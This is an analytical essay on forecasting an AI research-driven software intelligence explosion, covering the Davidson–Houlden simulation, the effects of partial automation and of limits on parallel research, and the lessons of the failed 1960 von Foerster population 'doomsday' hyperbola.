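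The second line lowers r linearly over the N doublings to the limit, where r reaches zero. It falls to 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r0 of those doublings, so progress starts to slow a sixth of the way to the limit if r0 is 1.2, and 58 per cent of the way if r0 is 2.4. With the exponents of the worked example and a limit a million times above the start, the rule gives a thousandfold gain after 24.4 months, almost the same as the table's figure.

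Davidson and Houlden say this way of lowering r is very specific and could err in either direction. In the online discussion of the paper, Davidson gave a reason to think it overestimates the size of the explosion. If r is 4 today and the limit is 15 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away, the rule keeps r above 1 for the first 11 of them, but r might well drop below 1 after a few.

The simulation takes four inputs:

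| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in orders of magnitude of training efficiency | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up comes from the 30 faster copies of each researcher. Five AI researchers were asked directly how much this would speed up AI progress, and their answers imply a 10-fold speed-up for software. Their answers to separate questions about each source of gain imply 28-fold. A survey about working with a tenth of the computing power implies 21-fold, and the growth law gives 15-fold. The analysis behind *AI 2027* gives 5-fold for AI that matches the best human coders and 417-fold for AI that matches the best researchers. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median than most of these because weaker AI systems will probably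 have found the easiest improvements before full automation arrives.

Davidson and Houlden also adjust their median for r to account for progress before full automation. They start from about 1.7 and subtract 0.5 because they expect software to move about three orders of magnitude closer to its limit by 2030. Returns fall as software approaches that limit, so r is already close to the threshold when the simulation begins.

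Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the limit by comparing AI training with human learning. They guess that the first AI able to take over the research will need about 10²⁸ operations to train, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years of learning. Training efficiency would therefore have to improve by about four orders of magnitude, give or take two, before AI learns as efficiently as people do.

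Davidson and Houlden then list ways to do better than the brain. The brain receives very little data for its number of connections, and training on more might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and relaxing the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100. The upper ends of all their factors multiply to 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to 10 because the total seemed extreme and some gains might overlap. Even the low end of the combined range, six orders of magnitude, far exceeds the largest well-documented gains in training efficiency, which are about two orders of magnitude.

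### What the simulation finds

Davidson and Houlden drew values for the inputs at random, ran the rule for each set, and counted how often it compressed a given amount of progress into a short time:

| Progress, at the recent overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

They round the one-year figures to 60 and 20 per cent and warn against trusting the exact numbers. They attribute half of recent AI progress to growth in computing power, which the simulation leaves out. Matching three years of overall progress therefore takes six years' worth of software progress.

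An initial speed-up of more than sixfold would do that in a year without any further acceleration. Under the paper's distribution, the chance of such a speed-up is 60 per cent, close to the simulation's result. The feedback initially speeds up progress in 58 per cent of runs and slows it down in the rest, and these effects roughly cancel over this amount of progress. Compressing ten years into one without further acceleration would require an initial 20-fold speed-up and a limit at least ten orders of magnitude away. The chance of both is only about 10 per cent, so the feedback accounts for the rest of the 18 per cent.

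With the median inputs, the feedback speeds progress up only slightly. Software at first doubles every 11 days. Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, so the limit is about 73 software doublings away. On a smooth version of their rule, progress becomes about a quarter faster, returns to its initial pace once training efficiency has grown by three and a half orders of magnitude, and keeps slowing. If r had stayed at 1.2, the blow-up date would have been 11 months after full automation. A millionfold gain in A would take 5.4 months with constant r, 6.4 with falling r and 7.5 with no feedback, so falling returns cancel about half of the time the feedback would save.

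The probabilities are most sensitive to r. One reader in the online discussion experimented with the model and found that r mattered somewhat more than the initial speed-up for the three-year result. For the ten-year result, either setting r to 3.6 or removing the limit raised the probability to about 60 per cent, while changing the initial speed-up moved it by only 5 to 10 points. The initial speed-up matters more for calendar dates. A value at the low end of its range cuts the worked example's 19 months to nine and a half, and a value at the high end cuts them to about 18 days.

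Another reader objected that the paper's length, growth model and random sampling made it seem more rigorous than the evidence justified. The reader asked why better data should be worth up to 300-fold, rather than three thousand or three million, and pointed out that much of the estimate for the initial speed-up came from asking five people to guess. Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles, and that writing the assumptions as equations lets other people replace them. But Davidson agreed that the estimate of the limit was especially speculative and that a much wider range would be fair, and removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it forecasts.

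The objection is much stronger against the ten-year figure than against the three-year one. When Davidson raised the upper end for gains beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, the ten-year probability rose by roughly ten percentage points, but the three-year probability hardly changed. Three years of progress uses up three orders of magnitude, and even the lowest limit in the simulation is six orders of magnitude away.

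### Before full automation

The simulation starts when AI systems do all the research, but the first shortened doubling may come earlier, while people still do much of it. Two effects then distort q in opposite directions.

One makes the feedback look too weak. Suppose AI systems supply a share s of research labour and are interchangeable with people, so that a 1 per cent rise in A raises total labour by only s per cent. Suppose also that the human workforce keeps growing at the rate that used to hold progress steady, which is β/λ times the growth rate of A, written g. Total labour then grows at sg + (1 − s)gβ/λ. Multiplying this by λ and subtracting βg, because ideas get harder to find, leaves s(λ − β)g. The feedback exponent therefore starts out as sε instead of ε. For ε = 0.39:

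| Share of research labour from AI | q | Calculated time left, in multiples of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.973 | 37 |
| 50% | 0.874 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 0.784 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 0.763 | 3.2 |

An observer who measures q when AI supplies a tenth of the labour will greatly overestimate the time left, because q falls as AI's share rises.

The other effect, gradual automation, makes the feedback look stronger than it is. When AI systems take over a task from people, research can speed up even if A stays the same, but each task can be automated only once. Suppose the median eightfold speed-up arrives over eight doublings instead of overnight. Each doubling is then 23 per cent shorter than the one before, so q is 0.77, almost the same as in the worked example. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an observer would predict a blow-up just under 20 months from the start. But if r turns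 out to be exactly 1 under full automation, doublings stop getting shorter after about 17 months, when people hand over the last task, and each one after that takes 17 days.

Doubling times alone can't separate the two effects. An observer also needs to know how quickly AI systems are taking over the work. If they are taking it over as fast as Anthropic reported for 2026, that could account for much of any recent shortening in doubling times.

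Gradual automation also reduces the speed-up still to come. In an example from Davidson and Houlden, full automation would make software progress 30 times as fast, but earlier systems have already made it ten times as fast, so only a factor of three remains. Dividing the current doubling time by 30 instead of three would give a tenth of the correct remaining time.

Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which the speed-up builds gradually, and their broad conclusions held. This version gave a higher chance of ten years of progress in one year, which puzzled a reader. Davidson explained that the original version had lowered r and the distance from the limit to account for progress before full automation, and the gradual version didn't need those adjustments. With the same inputs, gradual automation makes the explosion slower.

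People can limit the speed of research even when they do little of the work. If a tenth of the tasks still need human time, and the rest of the research has to wait for them, research can never go more than ten times as fast as it did with people alone. Halving the share of tasks that need people doubles this maximum. In the worked example, each doubling of A makes progress 1.31 times as fast. Once the human tasks limit the speed, their share must therefore fall by 24 per cent per doubling for doubling times to keep shrinking at the same rate. If the share stops falling, q rises to 1 and there is no longer a blow-up date.

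Software is only one of several feedback loops. In their earlier essay on automated research, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone can sustain an acceleration at about 50 per cent. They give about 65 per cent for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80 per cent for one in which it expands chip production. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such loops together. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so software does not have to pass the threshold alone.

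In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a blow-up within six years. Bottlenecks do not change that conclusion if task automation advances quickly enough. For someone who expects software on fixed hardware to fall short of the threshold, this correction shortens R from infinity to a few years. Six years is much longer than the 19 months in the worked example. The estimate also depends on how quickly people hand over the remaining tasks, which is as uncertain as r.

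### Limits on parallel research

All the calculations so far assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. In AI research, some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. A million automated researchers would also each need something useful to do, and a way to learn from one another's results.

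Trammell therefore takes the useful amount of research labour to be the smaller of the labour available and the labour that current tools can divide up and coordinate. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents raises the second amount. If that amount rises at least as fast as the supply of labour, the explosion goes ahead as before. If it rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, or progress settles into exponential growth at a higher rate.

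With the exponents of the worked example, ε falls from 0.39 to 0.25 if the amount of labour that researchers can coordinate is the limit from the start and grows in proportion to A^0.9 rather than A. The total time to the blow-up date then rises from 19 months to 28. If that labour grows only in proportion to A^0.72, ε is zero and there is no blow-up date.

But the limit may not apply at first. Automated researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs instantly, so Trammell thinks the switch from people to machines could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. If full automation begins with room for twice the existing labour, and that room grows as A^0.72, progress follows the worked example for about 12 months and then settles at one doubling every two months. With room for ten times the labour, the limit takes effect only after 18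 months, and the doubling time settles at about six days. In both cases the early doubling times shrink by the usual ratio, so an observer extrapolating from them would calculate a date for a blow-up that doesn't happen.

A limit on parallel work reduces the benefit of extra copies more than the benefit of faster thinking. Davidson and Houlden estimate that research initially speeds up 15-fold, with a factor of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers and a factor of 5.5 from each thinking 30 times as fast. If the extra copies were useless, the initial speed-up would still be 5.5-fold, and the remaining time would be 2.8 times as long as with the 15-fold speed-up. Trammell also expects AI systems to become more intelligent and more varied in how they think, and both changes would help research without adding researchers.

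Hardly anyone has measured how quickly coordination improves. It can't be inferred from METR's NanoGPT experiment, where the agents' progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, because the agents may have run out of easy ideas rather than gotten in each other's way. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time. This would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how far better coordination tools can raise that size.

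## How earlier forecasts of a finite date fared

In 1960, forecasters fitted a hyperbola to human population and put its blow-up date at 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. This is the best-documented forecast whose blow-up date has passed, so it can show how long a hyperbola keeps predicting well and how early an observer could tell that it had stopped.

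### The 1960 curve

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. In most species, crowding slows growth. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise as a power of the population N, which is the growth law of the research loop with N in place of A. Their best fit to 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, was

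N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The power of 0.99 corresponds to a feedback exponent of 1.01, so q is almost exactly ½, as in the halving series. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the doubling times this implies: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

The curve typically missed the population estimates by about 7 per cent, and the date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The exact day was a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. But von Foerster and his two co-authors took the fit itself seriously, and calculated that Charlemagne, with the population evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within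 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

Demographers objected at once that a population can't double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop, according to a report from *Science* that Slashdot reposted as *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time.

Dorn was right about the outcome but wrong about how soon it would come. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's projections were fairly accurate from the 1960s to the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. After that they failed badly. The formula gives about 54 billion people for mid-2023, when the actual population was 8.06 billion.

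### Sixty-three years of warning

The growth rate departed from the curve much earlier than the population did. According to Our World in Data, a statistics website, growth peaked at 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, three years after the forecast and 63 years before the date it predicted. To follow the curve, the growth rate had to keep rising, reaching 3 per cent a year by 1994.

The first clear errors appeared thirty years after population growth peaked. They took that long because the curve required growth of only 1.6 per cent in 1963, so the actual rate could fall for years and still be high enough. Even after it dropped below the required rate, the people added earlier kept the total close to the curve. In 1987, when growth had been slowing for 24 years, a paper listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* was still accurately titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

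Cohen attributes the failure to people choosing to have fewer children, which von Foerster had not allowed for. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The critics' biological limit played no part, because the curve's doubling time would not have fallen to nine months until about May 2025, with 120 billion people alive. Ord emphasises generation time, which gives a tighter limit. If a human generation is about 20 years, the curve required population to more than double in each generation from about 1987 onwards, which means more than four surviving children per couple, a number that was possible but that people didn't want.

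Rocha (2026), who discussed the 1960 paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never believed in the date. By Rocha's account, he wanted to show that extrapolation fails when a system can regulate itself, and to persuade people to limit population growth before shortages limited it. The 1960 paper supports this reading, since it proposes a "peoplo-stat" that would hold families to just above two children. As a conditional forecast, the date was not refuted. But estimating how much time is left requires knowing whether the condition will hold, and the fit contained no information about that.

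### The feedback behind the curve

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation for the hyperbola in 1993. More people produce more ideas, and better technology supports more people, who produce ideas faster still. Ord reports that Kremer found that over a million years the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population, which corresponds to a feedback exponent of about 1. In Kremer's equations, both population and productivity grow hyperbolically.

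Economic output followed a similar path. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that world output from the year 1 to 1973 fits a hyperbola in which output is inversely proportional to the square of the time left. This curve has a feedback exponent of ½, so each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last. Output would follow it if population and output per person each rose in inverse proportion to the time left.

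The loop fails if any one step in it fails. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that it broke when population growth slowed, because richer societies stopped turning extra wealth into more people, and therefore more researchers.

### The inverse-rate plot

An observer can look for this kind of break by plotting doubling times against the date, since on a hyperbolic curve they fall in a straight line to zero. The inverse-rate plot uses the reciprocal of the growth rate, g, instead. With t* for the blow-up date, the rule for the remaining time becomes

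1/g = ε · (t* − t)

The slope of the line is therefore −ε. Exponential growth gives a horizontal line.

Suppose A is growing by 10 per cent a month, and six months later by 12.5 per cent a month. The reciprocal of the growth rate has fallen from 10 months to 8. This is a fall of 2 months in six, so ε is 2/6, or ⅓. At that rate, the reciprocal will reach zero in another 24 months. After the first six of those months, it should be 6, which means growth of 16.7 per cent a month.

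If growth turns out to be 14.3 per cent instead, its reciprocal is 7, and the line through the last two points reaches zero after another 42 months. The blow-up date has moved two years later even though growth has accelerated throughout. If growth is still 12.5 per cent, that line is flat and there is no blow-up date.

Volcanologists and landslide engineers use the same plot, under the name "failure forecast method", to estimate when a volcano will erupt or a slope will collapse. The date on which their line reaches zero stands for a physical event, unlike the corresponding date for population or A.

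Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, apply the method to 206 population figures. They find that a hyperbola with a blow-up date in 2026 describes the first 290 years of the industrial era very well, but that growth has slowed over the last six decades instead of accelerating. They ran this test in hindsight and first smoothed the scattered historical estimates, which a forecaster working as the figures came in could not have done as well. They also warn that a curve fitted far from its blow-up date can match the data closely and still have large errors in its parameters.

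Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plots 1/N instead of the reciprocal of the growth rate. 1/N also falls in a straight line when ε is 1. The line that starts in about 1800 would reach zero in 2030, and the data bend away from it only after 2000. The reciprocal of the growth rate turned upwards in 1963, nearly four decades earlier. The growth rate is therefore better for early warning, and the observer doesn't need to know ε beforehand, but growth rates are noisier than levels.

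### Dates that move

Refitting the curve to later data does not reliably improve the date. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted a hyperbola with oscillations that speed up as the blow-up approaches. They estimated a date of 2052, plus or minus ten years, from both population and economic indices. That range does not overlap with the one from 1960. They expected growth to shift to a new kind of behaviour rather than become infinite, and thought the shift might already have begun. Population growth had by then been slowing for almost forty years.

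Their results also show that the data determine the date only loosely. Yakovenko reports that they tried blow-up dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got powers of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, differences too small to matter given the scatter in the data. These powers correspond to doubling ratios (q) of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.54, a narrow range that covers anything from 30 to 50 years of remaining time, counted from 2000.

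The table lists the dates an observer could have calculated at different times. For the two dates based only on a growth rate, ε is assumed to be 1.

| Data up to | Basis | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | Yakovenko's curve for growth since 10,000 BCE | 3130 |
| 1958 | Hyperbola of von Foerster and his co-authors | 2021 to 2032 |
| 1963 | Growth of 2.3 per cent a year | 2006 |
| 2000 | Johansen and Sornette | 2042 to 2062 |
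| 2020 | Growth of just under 1 per cent a year | about 2120 |

The 2020 growth rate comes from Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The first row casts doubt on the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I, because data up to 1700 give a date more than a thousand years too late. The date is so late because growth became much faster around 1700, a change Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A new source of growth can therefore bring the date forward by centuries, and a broken link can remove it.

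A forecaster can also keep the hyperbolic curve by moving its end date later. *Hominid evolution* (2010) used a later date than von Foerster's to fit the long record better, and reported that no significant deviation had yet become clearly observable. By then the growth rate had been falling for 47 years, but a few decades of slower growth are hard to see on a curve that covers all of human history.

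Yakovenko replaces the infinite population with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. That forecast already looks doubtful. World population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and grows by about 69 million a year. At that rate, it would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025.

### Felten's objection

The computer scientist Ed Felten doubts that such curves belong in forecasts. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he writes that almost nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. He adds that even faster-than-exponential growth need not reach infinity at a finite date, and that he knows of no theoretical reason to expect AI to do so.

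Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run. The population growth rate rose from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 per cent. Christiano agreed that this can't continue indefinitely, but thought the useful question was whether growth could reach 10 or 100 per cent a year before hitting a limit. Ord makes a similar case for AI, arguing that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still describe most of the increase in A.

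Growth with doubling times of 12/n months shows that Felten's second point is correct. The first is too strong, since the hyperbola described population well for nearly three centuries, and Kremer's model gives a theoretical reason for it. But the reply rests on very few cases. Population and economic output are two measurements of the same history, so they hardly count as independent examples, and both stopped following their curves in the second half of the twentieth century. Yakovenko's physical examples, such as a material whose electrical response becomes infinite at a certain temperature, involve changes with temperature, not growth over time.

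### What carries over to a research loop

The 5.5-year margin in the 1960 forecast measured how precisely the data determined the curve, but left out the chance that population would stop following it. A narrow range for R in a research loop likewise leaves out the chance that progress will stop following its curve. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted on Slashdot, says the lesson is that extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances is dangerous. Recent AI progress has also come in exceptional circumstances, with spending on computing growing several-fold a year.

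The record also suggests how far to trust an extrapolation. The 1960 fit covered two thousand years, but population rose about tenfold in that time, or a little over three doublings. The curve then predicted population well for roughly one more doubling, until the early 1990s. In the worked example with ε = 0.39, A rises tenfold in 11 months, and the next doubling takes less than two. If a research loop were predictable for the same number of doublings, a year of clear acceleration would justify forecasting only the next couple of months. One historical case can't establish such a rule, but it counts against extrapolating three observed doublings through twenty more, as with the *AI 2027* curve.

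The cause of the break applies less well to AI research. Population growth slowed because millions of couples each decided to have fewer children. Under full automation, research labour grows along with A without anyone having to decide to add researchers. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the old loop for this reason, by turning money directly into researchers.

People could still decide to use that labour for something else. Moving a fixed share of it away from research only delays the blow-up, but Li and colleagues show that the threshold changes if the diversion grows as a power of A. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, doublings stop getting shorter if the share of AI labour that goes into research falls by about 18 per cent each time A doubles. Falling birth rates had a comparable effect on population because they kept falling as societies grew richer. A company or a government would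 have to choose to cut the research share again at every doubling, and each cut would mean giving up faster progress.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues reach the more comforting conclusion that constraints will prevent a singularity in AI, as they did in human population. Constraints will certainly keep A finite. But population left its growth curve after about one further doubling, and we can't tell from the demographic record whether software would leave its own curve after one doubling or twenty.
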